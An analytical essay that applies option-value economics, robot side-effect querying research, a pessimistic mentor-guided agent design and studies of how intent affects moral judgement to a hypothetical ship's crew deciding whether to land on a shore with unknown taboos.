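Economists worked out what waiting is worth in the 1970s, in connection with wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in an article of the same year, considered developments that nobody can undo. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in its simplest form. An owner can develop a tract of land now or later, and learns at the start of the second period how valuable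 each use will be. Developing now settles both periods. Preserving now leaves the second choice open, and the owner then makes it knowing the facts. The advantage of choosing later is

E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y])

where X and Y are the later benefits of preserving and developing, and E stands for expected value. The first term is what the owner expects from picking the better use after learning which one it is. The second is what he expects from picking now. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. An analyst who puts average benefits in place of uncertain ones leaves it out, as Fisher admits to having done himself.

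Suppose the crew has a week's water (B = 10, L = 300, C = 5) and thinks there is a 4% chance that the people ashore forbid landing. Landing now is worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 300 = −2.4, and never landing is worth −5, so the crew should land under the break-even rule. But suppose that waiting another day offshore would reveal whether landing is forbidden, but would reduce the payoff by 5. There is a 96% chance that the crew then lands safely and gains 10, and a 4% chance that it learns to stay away and loses 5. That comes to 9.4, or 4.4 after subtracting 5 for the delay, so waiting is the best of the three options.

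The crew should give up to 11.8 for the day, the gap between 9.4 and −2.4. Arrow and Fisher called this amount quasi-option value. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, writing about business investment, instead measured how much better off someone is for being free to postpone, which is 6.8 for the crew. Fisher argued that the two measures are formally equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the first, the value of learning to someone who has held back, from the second, the net value of holding back. The crew's figures fit Traeger's account, since they differ by the 5 that the crew loses by waiting the day.

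If the crew can also wait, there are two break-even points instead of one. The crew should land at once if p is below 1.7%, give up on the shore if p is above 66.7%, and wait if p is in between. Learning the rule is most valuable when p is 4.8%, the old break-even point between landing and staying away.

This depends on the day revealing something. An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to gather new information as a third necessary element, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. If the day might reveal the rule but would otherwise teach the crew nothing, the chance of revealing it must be at least 42% for waiting to be better than landing. If no observation could settle the rule, as some people say of messages to other stars, a delay only wastes time. Waiting can also do too much harm. Suppose the casks are nearly dry, so that the crew lose 200 by waiting another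 day and a further 200 by going without. Learning that landing is forbidden would then save them only 100, the difference between L and C, which can never justify the loss from waiting.

The 1974 result establishes that when a choice is all-or-nothing, the prospect of learning never counts in favour of committing early. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarise it as showing that people facing such a choice will delay, even when waiting has disadvantages. That is too strong as a rule of conduct, because the crew should land at once if p is 1%. For choices of degree, such as how many boats to send, other economists have described cases in which the prospect of learning leads people to commit more. Narain and colleagues reply that the genuine cases are special and probably unimportant in practice.

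### A question that may offend

In the land model, information arrives without anyone having to seek it. The crew, however, may have to ask the people ashore whether they permit a landing, and those people, unlike a forest, may object to being asked.

Suppose that asking takes the same day and gets the crew a reliable answer, but that the question gives offence with probability r, at a loss of 300. Asking is then worth (1 − r) × 4.4 − r × 300, which is better than landing at once only if r is below about 2.2%. Above that, the crew should land without asking, even though landing has a 4% chance of breaking the rule. The threshold is lower than 4% mainly because asking also takes a day, and the answer will most likely be yes. Even if asking took no time, it would be better than landing at once only if r were below 3.8%, slightly less than the risk of landing.

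Whatever the value of p, the crew can accept at most about a 3% risk of offence. That maximum occurs when p is 4.8%. If the crew is surer about the rule, in either direction, an answer is worth less and so justifies less risk.

The crew can tolerate a much higher risk of getting a misleading answer than of causing offence by asking. Suppose people who forbid landing never took offence at the question but sometimes seemed to say yes, out of politeness or because of a misunderstanding. Asking would still be better than landing at once if this happened less than 58% of the time.

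People who forbid landing on a beach are probably also the most likely to resent a question about it, since the beach matters to them. Suppose the question offends only people who forbid landing. Then the crew can accept up to a 59% chance that such people will be furious at it. The overall risk of offence is still only about 2.3%, but a crew that is fairly sure most peoples let strangers drink can worry less about asking. Asking is worst when the landing would have been fine and the question itself is the insult. A host may take it to mean that the visitor expected to be refused. Asking the wrong person can also insult the right one, a serious danger for visitors who misjudge who has authority as often as the French did in the Bay of Islands.

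### Free, locked and unknown

If questions are a burden, the newcomer should ask as few as possible and choose them well. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, turned this into a planning problem for a robot that works for a human user. The robot knows how its surroundings behave but not which changes the user would mind. It describes the surroundings as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet clean, and sorts them into three groups. It may change free features, such as its own position, but never locked ones, such as the state of a priceless vase. The rest are unknown, and it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

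The robot then looks for the best plan that leaves every locked or unknown feature as it was. Zhang and colleagues find this plan by linear programming, a standard method of maximising a total under constraints. The program calculates how often the robot expects to take each action in each situation, and sets that number to zero wherever a locked or unknown feature has changed.

Treating every unknown feature as locked amounts to setting p at 100%. A crew that did this would stay aboard until somebody invited it ashore. The robot can be this cautious because its questions never offend and the answers are always true, although asking does use up the user's patience.

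In the main example, the robot must reach a switch and turn it off as quickly as is safely possible. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. The other routes go through an open door and then a closed inner door. On the way, the robot can push aside either the first or the second box, or take longer and walk round all the boxes, which may contain something fragile. There is also a third box and an outer door.

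To find out which features are worth asking about, the robot first plans as if all the unknown ones were free to change. The best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. The robot plans again with the carpet locked, and the new plan moves the first box and opens the inner door, so those two are relevant as well. With the first box also locked, the plan moves the second box. The robot continues until no combination of locked features reveals another relevant one. No plan touches the third box or the outer door, so the robot never asks about them. The four relevant features give 16 possible combinations of locks, including no locks, but the robot can skip 11 of them because an earlier plan already covers them.

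The robot may then interrupt the user once, with a question about a limited number of features. To choose among the possible questions, it applies minimax regret, the rule that limits the largest shortfall. For each question Q, it computes

MR(Q) = max [u(Q′, F) − u(Q, F)]

where F is the set of features that are really free, Q′ is any other question of the same size, and u is the value of the best plan that the robot can safely follow after hearing the answer. The maximum covers every Q′ and every F. The robot asks the question with the smallest MR.

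As an example with invented distances, suppose the robot already knows a safe detour of 20 steps and may ask about two features. The carpet route takes 6 steps, the route past the first box 9, the route past the second box 10, and the route around the boxes 12. The last three all go through the inner door.

| Question about | Worst case for that question | Steps needed | Steps after the best question | Regret |
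|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and inner door | Only the first box and the inner door are free | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Carpet and first box | Only the first box and the inner door are free | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| First box and inner door | Only the carpet is free | 20 | 6 | 14 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the inner door. The first box matters less because it saves only 3 steps, and only if the door is free too.

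Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 randomly generated rooms of 6 by 6 squares. Each room had ten carpets of unknown status, and crossing a carpet carried a smaller penalty than crossing bare floor. Their program always found a question as good as the best one found by exhaustive search, and its running time grew much more slowly as questions were allowed to cover more carpets. A simpler method that adds one promising set of carpets at a time did nearly as well for small questions. The program's advantage was greatest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant, while any method worked when it could ask about nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues also gave each carpet a probability of being free to cross. When this probability was very low, questions rarely helped, however well the robot chose them.

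The method needs a complete list of features, which a newcomer doesn't have. Nobody in Marion's crew, for example, would have listed "whether drowned men have washed up here". The method also assumes that learning about one feature tells you nothing about the others, although Zhang and colleagues suggest relaxing this, for example by asking about one box if all boxes have the same status. The idea of relevance is still useful to a newcomer. A crew that wants water should ask only about things it would do if allowed, because each question could give offence.

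### When no safe plan is known

The 2018 method improves on a safe plan that the robot already has. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, don't assume that the robot has one. Every route to the switch now changes something that might be off limits. The robot could stand still and disturb nothing, but they don't count this as safe because failing to do the job would also surprise the user unpleasantly. In effect, this adds an obligation to do the job. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either has a safe plan or can prove that none exists, in which case it reports that it can't do the job safely.

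A safe plan exists if at least one of the useful plans would change only free features, and no safe plan exists if every useful plan would change at least one locked feature. The robot doesn't know in advance which of these it will need to prove, so a good question makes progress toward both proofs.

In a small example, both routes to the switch involve changing a carpet. One route also changes a door, and the other a box. Suppose the carpet is free to change with probability 50%, and the door and box with probability 60% each. The robot should ask about the carpet first, even though the door is more likely to be free, because a locked carpet rules out both routes. This takes 1.7 questions on average, against 2.24 if it starts with the door and box. If the carpet is instead free with probability 90% and the others with only 10% each, the robot should start with the door and box, since two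 refusals mean the job is impossible. This takes 2.09 questions on average, against 2.71 if it starts with the carpet.

For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues use rules of thumb that pick the feature likely to advance the two proofs most. They tested these rules in grids with 10 to 14 carpets and some walls, running 200 trials for each setting. The rules needed close to the minimum number of questions. With 14 carpets, the exact calculation took about 41 seconds per question, and the rules took far less time. One of the rules also came closest to the minimum in a larger grid with 40 carpets.

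Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, object that a robot built this way gives up as soon as some side effect is unavoidable. If pushing a box round a rug takes ten times as long as pushing it across, the user may prefer a little dirt on the rug. Their robot starts out unaware of side effects and learns about them from people's corrections or by trying things out. A slack setting then limits how much worse it may do at its main task to avoid them. In a second approach, a person rearranges the room so that the robot does less damage.

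This is a fair criticism for rugs, and Saisubramanian and colleagues confine it to undesirable but not catastrophic harm. A newcomer can't learn about a taboo from corrections, because the first correction may be the disaster itself. Their second approach is more promising. Its closest equivalent on the shore would be for the inhabitants to mark the forbidden beach. This would take little effort, and the crew wouldn't need to ask a question it might not think of.

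### A pessimist with a guide

Sometimes the newcomer has a guide who knows the place and can act on its behalf. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised learning agent with such a mentor. The agent earns rewards between 0 and 1 and considers a vast set of hypotheses about how the world works. It adds hypotheses to a shortlist, most likely first, until their combined probability exceeds a number β. It then applies maximin to the shortlist, choosing the plan whose worst expected reward under any of these hypotheses is highest.

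An agent might have only two hypotheses, that landing is allowed (96% likely) or forbidden (4%). With β = 95%, it would keep only the first and land. With β = 97%, it would keep both and judge landing by its worst case. So β determines how unlikely a danger must be for the agent to ignore it.

At every step, the agent also considers letting the mentor act instead. It randomly draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, according to its beliefs, and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. The mentor acts if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if the agent's best worst-case figure is zero.

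Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring shrinks toward zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event that a computer could recognise within set limits, the agent's collection includes a world exactly like the real one, except that all rewards stop for ever once the event occurs. Until it does occur, both worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour the real one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the doomed world among its hypotheses, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or lets the mentor decide. The probability that it never causes the event before the mentor has done so is at least

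1 − (1 − β) / d

where d is the probability that it gave the doomed world at the start. If d is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β = 99.999%.

This is close to what a newcomer needs to avoid unknown taboos, because nobody has to describe the forbidden act in advance. The agent treats any unprecedented act as a possible disaster, and counts what the mentor has done as precedent. But the guarantee depends on the mentor, who could lead the agent to break a taboo if he has a quarrel of his own. A stranger also may not be allowed to do everything that a local mentor can.

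The agent's overall conduct can also differ from the mentor's, however high β is. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses the action with the higher reward more than half the time. Similarly, a guest who eats only dishes the host has eaten, but always takes the best one, might give offence without doing anything new.

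Pessimism makes the agent less useful. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, michaelcohen (2020) concedes that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. The researcher Rohin Shah comments there that a safe enough agent might always defer. Cohen and Hutter prove that deferring becomes rare, but this doesn't fully resolve Shah's worry because they don't show when that will happen. The agent would also need an impossible amount of computing power unless its collection of hypotheses were very simple. The design shows that an agent can be coherently cautious about possibilities it hasn't imagined without deferring forever, but a crew with a week's water can't rely on a long-run guarantee.

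### Small steps toward an unseen line

Newcomers without a guide are often advised to take small, reversible steps. Suppose the people ashore let a ship's crew onto the beach but not past an invisible line, which is equally likely to lie at any of the first 100 paces inland. A spring lies 20 paces in. Going there carries a 20% risk of crossing the line, whether the crew runs or moves slowly.

Small steps reduce how far the crew goes beyond the line. If the inhabitants shout at once and each pace too far adds a loss of 3, a crew that stops at the first shout loses 3. A crew that runs the whole 100 paces before looking round goes about 50 paces too far and loses about 150. Small steps also let the crew stop as soon as it has what it came for, and ground it has crossed without trouble is safe to cross again. But if crossing the line at all brings a loss of 300, a crew that crosses it in small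 steps loses as much as one that runs.

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, analyse the same problem with temperature in place of paces. There may be a threshold beyond which the climate changes permanently. The policymaker doesn't know where it is, but learns that it isn't at any temperature the world has already reached. In their simulations, the possibility of a threshold raises the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45% and lowers peak warming by up to half a degree Celsius. Every step in such a model is reversible except the one that crosses the threshold. For example, cooling the planet afterwards wouldn't restore melted ice sheets.

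Lemoine and Traeger also point out that a threshold not yet found is more likely to lie in what remains unexplored. On the beach, the first pace carries a 1% risk. After 50 safe paces the next one carries 2%, and after 90 it carries 10%. A crew that grows bolder with each safe pace is therefore making a mistake, unless it has good reason to think there may be no line. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), the published version of the model, likewise finds that possible thresholds raise the best carbon tax by more as time passes.

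All this assumes that the crew would know if it had crossed the line. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies the case in which it wouldn't. In the paper's model, crossing the threshold has no visible effect, but from then on a catastrophe can strike at any time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the crew's camp is beyond the line, and that a camp beyond it has a 20% chance of provoking an attack each day. After a quiet week in the same place, the chance that the camp is beyond the line falls to 5%. If the crew only moved there this morning, the chance is still 20%, however many quiet days it spent nearer the sea. A newcomer that wants to learn from small steps must therefore pause after each one for at least as long as a response would take. If the crew waits a few days after each pace, reaching the spring might take months.

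Guillouet and Martimort also find that surviving can be a reason for more caution. Days without a catastrophe suggest that the decision-maker has not yet crossed the threshold, so she still has something to lose by crossing it. If she becomes almost sure that she has crossed it, she stops holding back, because in the model nothing she does afterwards can make a catastrophe more likely. That assumption doesn't fit people well. A second offence usually makes them angrier, and an apology may calm them, so a crew that suspects it has already crossed the threshold still has good reason to be careful.

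Unreliable signs can also make an agent keep changing course. In Tankov's (2025) model of emission cuts, noise obscures whether the climate has tipped, and the best policy alternates between strict and lax periods as the perceived danger rises and falls. A crew that behaved like this would advance, retreat and advance again. Unlike the climate, people on a beach would interpret these movements, and they might well think that the strangers were preparing an attack.

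### When the first step is the breach

"Reversible" is also harder to define than the advice suggests. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) remarks that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. In an extension of their room example, Zhang and colleagues let the robot treat a door as revertible, so it may open the door if it closes it again before finishing. But one of their reasons for minding open doors is that the cat may escape, and closing the door won't bring it back. Similarly, strangers who land a boat and row away may leave the beach as it was, but the people who watched now know that they came ashore.

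The advice fails completely where even the smallest useful step is a violation. In the Bay of Islands, a short haul of the net would have touched the sacred water just as a long one did. A single afternoon's visit can infect an isolated people.

The value of a test depends heavily on whether the test itself can offend. Suppose the crew with a week's water and p = 4% rows to within hailing distance and watches for a reaction, leaving if the people wave it off and landing otherwise. If landing is forbidden, there is an 80% chance that they wave it off. If landing is allowed, there is a 5% chance that they seem to. If coming that close never offends anybody, the test is worth about +6.3, compared with −2.4 for landing directly. If coming that close is itself a breach wherever landing is, the test is worth −3.1, slightly worse than landing directly, because the crew runs the same risk and will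 sometimes also row away from a shore where it could have landed.

A good test is therefore an act that would draw a quick, mild response from the norm-holder, even if the norm-holder forbids the larger act. A small act won't necessarily draw such a response. Stepping onto the sand for a moment is a smaller act than spending an hour offshore in full view, but the people are more likely to forbid it.

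The crew can also anchor well out, hold up an empty cask and wait to see whether anyone points to a stream or paddles out with water. This lets the people who know the rules decide how close the crew comes. If nobody responds, the crew has used up a day's water and learnt little, because the people ashore may not have understood the gesture.

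## How violators who did not know the rule are judged

A crew that can't get an answer may land anyway and learn only afterwards that the beach was forbidden. The loss L from the breach, treated so far as a fixed number, depends partly on what the people ashore think of the crew, and especially on whether they believe the crew didn't know the rule.

### Ignorance or defiance

The people ashore can see strangers on their beach but can't tell whether the strangers know the rule. Suppose 80% of newcomers are ignorant of the rule and break it by accident 10% of the time, while the other 20% are defiant and always break it. Out of 1,000 newcomers, 80 ignorant and 200 defiant ones break the rule. Only 29% of breaches therefore come from ignorant newcomers, even though most newcomers mean no harm.

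Whether the norm-holder should punish at those odds depends on how bad it considers each possible mistake. With 200 defiant violators for every 80 ignorant ones, punishing every violator is better than punishing none, unless wronging an ignorant newcomer is more than 2.5 times as bad as letting a defiant violator go.

The 29% depends heavily on how often ignorant newcomers break the rule. If the rule is so hard to guess that half of them break it, 67% of breaches are innocent, but if only 1% of them do, the figure is under 4%. Ignorance is therefore most believable when the rule is hardest to guess, but people who grew up with a rule may find it obvious and underestimate how easily a stranger could miss it.

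The newcomer's behavior is also evidence of whether they knew the rule. Suppose 90% of ignorant violators act in full view, because they see nothing to hide, but only 20% of defiant ones do. An open breach is then innocent 64% of the time and a concealed one about 5% of the time. A crew that lands quietly at night to avoid disturbing anyone is therefore likely to be judged defiant, even if it did not know the rule. This evidence loses its value once defiant newcomers learn that acting openly earns leniency.

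### How much innocent intentions help

All this matters only if the norm-holder treats ignorant violators differently. Cushman (2008) describes two drivers who seem to have behaved equally badly. Hal hits a tree and gets a $250 ticket, while Peter kills a girl and faces between 2.5 and 15 years in prison. According to a review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, people generally judge how wrong an act was mainly by what the agent wanted and believed, but give the outcome far more weight when they assign blame and punishment. A newcomer might therefore persuade everyone that it did nothing wrong and still be punished.

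Young and Saxe (2011), in *When ignorance is no excuse*, tested whether intent matters equally for different kinds of rule. They gave each of 241 online participants one short scenario in which someone, knowingly or by accident, harmed another person (by poisoning them or setting off an allergy), committed incest, or consumed something taboo (dog meat or urine). Participants rated how morally wrong the act was from 1 to 7.

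| Act | Done knowingly | Done by accident | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 6.68 | 2.05 | 4.63 |
| Incest | 6.03 | 4.24 | 1.79 |
| Taboo food or drink | 6.29 | 5.28 | 1.01 |

Young and Saxe asked new participants to rate accidental incest and accidental poisoning for control, knowledge and intention, and the ratings were about equal. This suggests that the earlier participants did not simply doubt that anyone could sleep with a sibling unknowingly. Guilty intentions also mattered less for incest. A failed attempt to harm someone scored 6.00, against 4.20 for sleeping with a person wrongly believed to be a sibling. When the sibling was real and a fire alarm interrupted the couple, the score rose to 5.65, so participants seem to have cared how close the incest came to happening. FORRT's *When ignorance is no excuse*, an index of replication attempts, lists one repeat of most of these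 experiments, from 2021, as successful.

Young and Saxe set out to study Western adults. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, put similar questions to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, ranging from hunter-gatherers to herders and gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and the rural community of Storozhnitsa. Participants heard stories about a blow, a theft, the poisoning of a village well and a breach of a food taboo. The stories varied in whether the person acted on purpose or by accident, or in whether the person had a motive to do it or to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

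Participants judged the violators on a five-point scale. Across all the stories, the odds of a judgement one step more severe were 5 times as high when the violator had intent or a motive. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo, an effect that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. How much intent mattered also varied least between societies for the food taboo. Among the Himba of Namibia and on Yasawa in Fiji, intent made no significant difference overall. Yasawa lies in a part of the Pacific where anthropologists have reported norms against speculating about other people's reasons.

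In both studies, good intentions helped least when someone broke the kind of rule that a newcomer most fears breaking. But Barrett and colleagues' participants thought breaking the food taboo harmed the victim less than any of the other acts, so the food rule may have been fairly minor and not a taboo in this report's sense. A Cognition and Culture blog post, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, accuses the study of "many serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses". A few short stories are also thin evidence of how a whole society judges.

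### Not knowing the rule

A more basic problem is that the crew doesn't know the rule, while most of this research concerns people who know the rule but are wrong about a fact, such as whose bag they are picking up.

The closest test in Barrett and colleagues' study is a story about a person who hits a weak man to toughen him up. The attacker thinks this is praiseworthy, but the community doesn't. No society treated the attacker's belief as an excuse. This is somewhat discouraging for a stranger who had never heard of a rule, but it doesn't show that people would refuse to excuse one, since holding a different moral view isn't ignorance, and the attack hurt someone.

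Necessity was a much better excuse. Almost every society largely forgave a person who struck someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Even people on Yasawa, where intent had made no difference, accepted this excuse. A crew caught at a forbidden stream may therefore do better to show its empty casks than to plead ignorance, although the study tested necessity only as an excuse for hitting someone, not for breaking a taboo.

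The norm-holder may also accept that a violator is innocent and still demand a response. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe how people in Madagascar respond to incest. People there believe that catastrophe follows even if the couple didn't know they were related, that punishment falls on innocent people, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet they fully understand the role of intention, even in cases of incest. Astuti and Bloch argue that people are considering both who is to blame and what the act means for society. If that is right, a newcomer that proves its innocence has addressed only the question of blame.

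People judge a violator more harshly if the violator is a stranger. In an American study cited by Kupfer and colleagues, learning that a violation was accidental or had a good reason behind it reduced strong political partisans' blame less when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. People also infer a state of mind from character. In another experiment they cite, a driver caused an accident while speeding home to hide either cocaine or an anniversary present. Participants thought worse of the driver's state of mind in the cocaine version, although the accident was the same. The norm-holder's view of why the crew came may therefore affect whether it believes the landing was a mistake.

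### Norm-holders that are not human

None of these studies shows how a non-human norm-holder would judge, but there is a general reason to expect some interest in intent. An enforcer wants to predict what a violator will do next, and a violator that didn't know the rule is less likely to break it again once somebody explains it. Barrett and colleagues make a similar point about evolution, suggesting that agents able to monitor mental states might benefit from using intent to predict behaviour. This reasoning would apply to any enforcer that can tell what the newcomer knew.

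But people may not make the effort to find out what a violator knew. Kupfer and colleagues propose that people consider a wrongdoer's mind when the expected benefits outweigh the effort and the social risks. People who are mentally overloaded can still recognise that a harm was accidental, but they judge it more harshly than they otherwise would. A norm-holder of a very different kind might find it even harder to tell what a newcomer was thinking, or might be able to tell immediately. The purity results are the least safe to apply to such a norm-holder, because they may depend on something particular to human psychology.

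Members of a single species differ on whether poisoning a well by accident is any better than doing it on purpose, so a newcomer has little basis for assuming that an unfamiliar kind of agent would excuse it. With a week's water, the crew's break-even probability was 4.8%. If the crew expects the norm-holder to excuse half of all innocent breaches, L falls from 300 to 150 and the break-even probability rises to 9.4%. If that expectation is wrong, the crew has accepted nearly twice the risk it should have.

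### Why a norm-holder may refuse the excuse

Strict liability means holding a violator responsible regardless of what it knew or intended. Even societies that usually care a great deal about intent apply it in some cases, and Barrett and colleagues give speeding in Los Angeles as an example. One argument for strict liability is that newcomers try less hard to learn the rules when ignorance is accepted as an excuse.

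Suppose learning the rules costs a newcomer 10 and cuts its chance of a breach from 10% to 1%, and the sanction is 300. If the norm-holder excuses a share e of all breaches, learning saves the newcomer

(0.10 − 0.01) × 300 × (1 − e) = 27 × (1 − e)

This is more than 10 only if e is below 1 − 10/27, or about 63%. If the norm-holder excuses a larger share of breaches, newcomers stop learning the rule and commit ten times as many. A norm-holder that excused nine breaches in ten could preserve the incentive to learn only by raising the sanction for the tenth above 1,111, which would be harsh on the person who committed it.

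A second argument is that anyone can plead ignorance. If the norm-holder accepts every plea, defiant violators will plead ignorance too, and nobody will be sanctioned. Checking each plea takes effort, and the norm-holder will sometimes misjudge one.

The norm-holder could instead excuse only newcomers that had tried to learn. A newcomer that learned would then lose only the 10 it spent on learning, while one that didn't try would face an expected sanction of 30. The difference is 20, compared with 17 under strict liability, so newcomers have a stronger incentive to learn. This rule also never punishes a careful newcomer. It fits the research that Kupfer and colleagues review, in which people punish accidents partly because they think the person should have been more careful. But the norm-holder has to verify the newcomer's effort, which may be no easier than verifying its ignorance.

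The incentive argument is weakest for opaque norms. If learning the rules means a loss of 40, no newcomer will accept that to avoid a loss of at most 27, and strict liability only punishes visitors or keeps them away. Strict liability also discourages short visits more than long ones. Suppose each visit is worth 10 to the newcomer, and learning the rules means a single loss of 10. One visit then yields 10 − 10 − 3 = −3 after learning and 10 − 30 = −20 without it, so the newcomer stays away. Ten visits yield 100 − 10 − 30 = 60 after learning. This may suit a people that wants regular trading partners but no passing ships.

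### Publishing rules and forgiving first offences

The norm-holder can also make the rules easier to learn. If it marks the forbidden beach, so that learning costs only 1, newcomers will keep learning unless it excuses more than about 96% of breaches. It can therefore be much more lenient. Marking the beach also makes defiance easier to recognise, because when ignorant newcomers break the rule 1% of the time instead of 10%, only about one breach in 26 is innocent.

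Courts have sometimes required proof that a violator knew of the rule or probably knew of it. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the United States Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had failed to register with the Los Angeles authorities as a convicted felon, because nobody had shown such knowledge. The Court stressed that her offence consisted of doing nothing, which gave her no occasion to ask about the law. A newcomer that unknowingly breaks an obligation by staying aboard is in much the same position.

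Publishing a list of taboos has disadvantages for the norm-holder. An enemy can learn from it how to give offence, and readers may assume that anything left off it is allowed. Some people may also consider the subject too sacred to discuss with strangers.

Forgiving first offences lets the norm-holder learn from who reoffends. Of the 1,000 newcomers, 280 commit a first breach, 80 out of ignorance and 200 in defiance. The norm-holder explains the rule to all 280 and punishes nobody. If each ignorant violator then has a 1% chance of a second breach, fewer than one of the 80 is expected to reoffend, while all 200 defiant violators will. More than 99% of second breaches are therefore deliberate. The norm-holder has spared about 79 innocent newcomers and put up with 200 more defiant breaches, the same ratio of roughly 2.5 to one as when punishing everyone at once.

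This works well for minor rules but badly for taboos, because the first breach may do all the damage. It also depends on recognising the offender. If every ship comes only once, every breach is a first offence and nobody has a reason to learn the rule. The norm-holder could keep a record for each nation instead of each ship, as Māori in effect did after Marion's visit, but would then punish the next captain for a breach he had nothing to do with.

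### When an apology means something

Ignorant violators are more likely to regret the breach, but defiant ones can apologise just as easily. If an apology takes 200 off the sanction and violators lose nothing by making it, everyone will apologise, and 71% of the apologies will come from defiant violators. The norm-holder can treat an apology as credible evidence of ignorance only if a defiant violator would lose more by apologising than it would gain.

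To separate ignorant violators from defiant ones, an apology has to hurt the defiant ones more. If each would lose 150 by handing over an anchor, both will do it for a discount of 200, and if each would lose 250, neither will. Suppose instead that the apology consists of returning everything taken and keeping away from the beach for a year. An ignorant crew that can find water elsewhere might lose 40, while a defiant crew that came for that beach in particular might lose 250. With a discount of 200, only the ignorant crew apologises. If the norm-holder waives the whole 300, the defiant crew apologises as well, so the apology separates the two only if forgiveness is partial.

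Unlike a defiant newcomer, an innocent one may not know that it has anything to apologise for, which rule it broke, whom to address or what counts as an apology. If it apologises vaguely just in case, it could end up confessing to something the norm-holder hadn't noticed.

### Why payment can make things worse

Offering to pay for breaking a taboo may make things worse, because the offer treats the breach as a purchase. Most people offer to pay after breaking a neighbour's window, and in that case the offer usually helps.

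Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied how people react to such trades. In one experiment, 228 participants read about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Their outrage, on a seven-point scale, averaged 5.71 if the director chose the other needs after long thought and 5.14 if he chose them quickly. If he saved the boy, it averaged 3.43 when he had to think hard about it and 1.51 when he decided quickly. So participants thought less of the director for considering the other needs, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for taking his time.

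This is awkward for a newcomer that uses the break-even formula, since weighing a taboo against water is the kind of reasoning that provokes outrage. The formula may still be the right way to decide, but the crew shouldn't explain it to the people ashore. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a trade against a sacred value once somebody describes it as routine or tragic, so a captain would do better to talk about his men's lives than about his schedule, if their lives were really at stake.

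In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested offers of payment in a real dispute. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the proposed compromises. The researchers called participants moral absolutists if they also ruled out any trade over the issue, however great the benefit to their people. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers and 54% of the students.

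Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first contained only the compromise, such as giving up East Jerusalem. The second added a material benefit, such as $1,000 a year for each Palestinian family for ten years. In the third, the other side also gave up something sacred to it, with no practical gain for the participant's side.

The material benefit made people who weren't absolutists less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Among absolutists, the symbolic concession roughly halved the odds that Palestinian students would express intense anger and disgust, and cut settlers' odds of intense support for violence to a quarter. One symbolic concession included an Israeli apology for all wrongs done to the Palestinian people, but it also recognized their right to a state,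 so we can't tell from the study how much the apology contributed.

The deals were hypothetical, and people may behave differently when the money is real. But the participants cared deeply about the issue, which is an advantage over the usual samples. *Reframing Sacred Values* points out that researchers more often rely on self-recruited American students. A study of Iran's nuclear programme found a similar result. According to Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, participants who considered the programme sacred expressed more anger at a deal when it included $40 billion.

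The experiments did not test compensation after an innocent breach. They offered money for consent to a future loss, whereas a crew that has already trampled a burial ground is offering to make up for a past one. Many societies accept goods as part of making amends, and taking possessions was one form of utu. The danger is probably that a newcomer who chooses the payment appears to be naming a price. It is safer to ask what would put things right and do it, even if it is a ceremony that seems to repair nothing. If nobody will answer, the experiments suggest giving up something the newcomer holds dear rather than something the other side could use. The crew might leave its dead captain's sword, for example, rather than a barrel of nails.

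### False claims of taboo

A newcomer that takes taboos seriously is easy to exploit. Anyone who wants to keep a spring for himself can say that it is sacred, and the newcomer can't tell whether the taboo is real. The norm-holder also can't tell whether a newcomer that broke a taboo was really ignorant of it.

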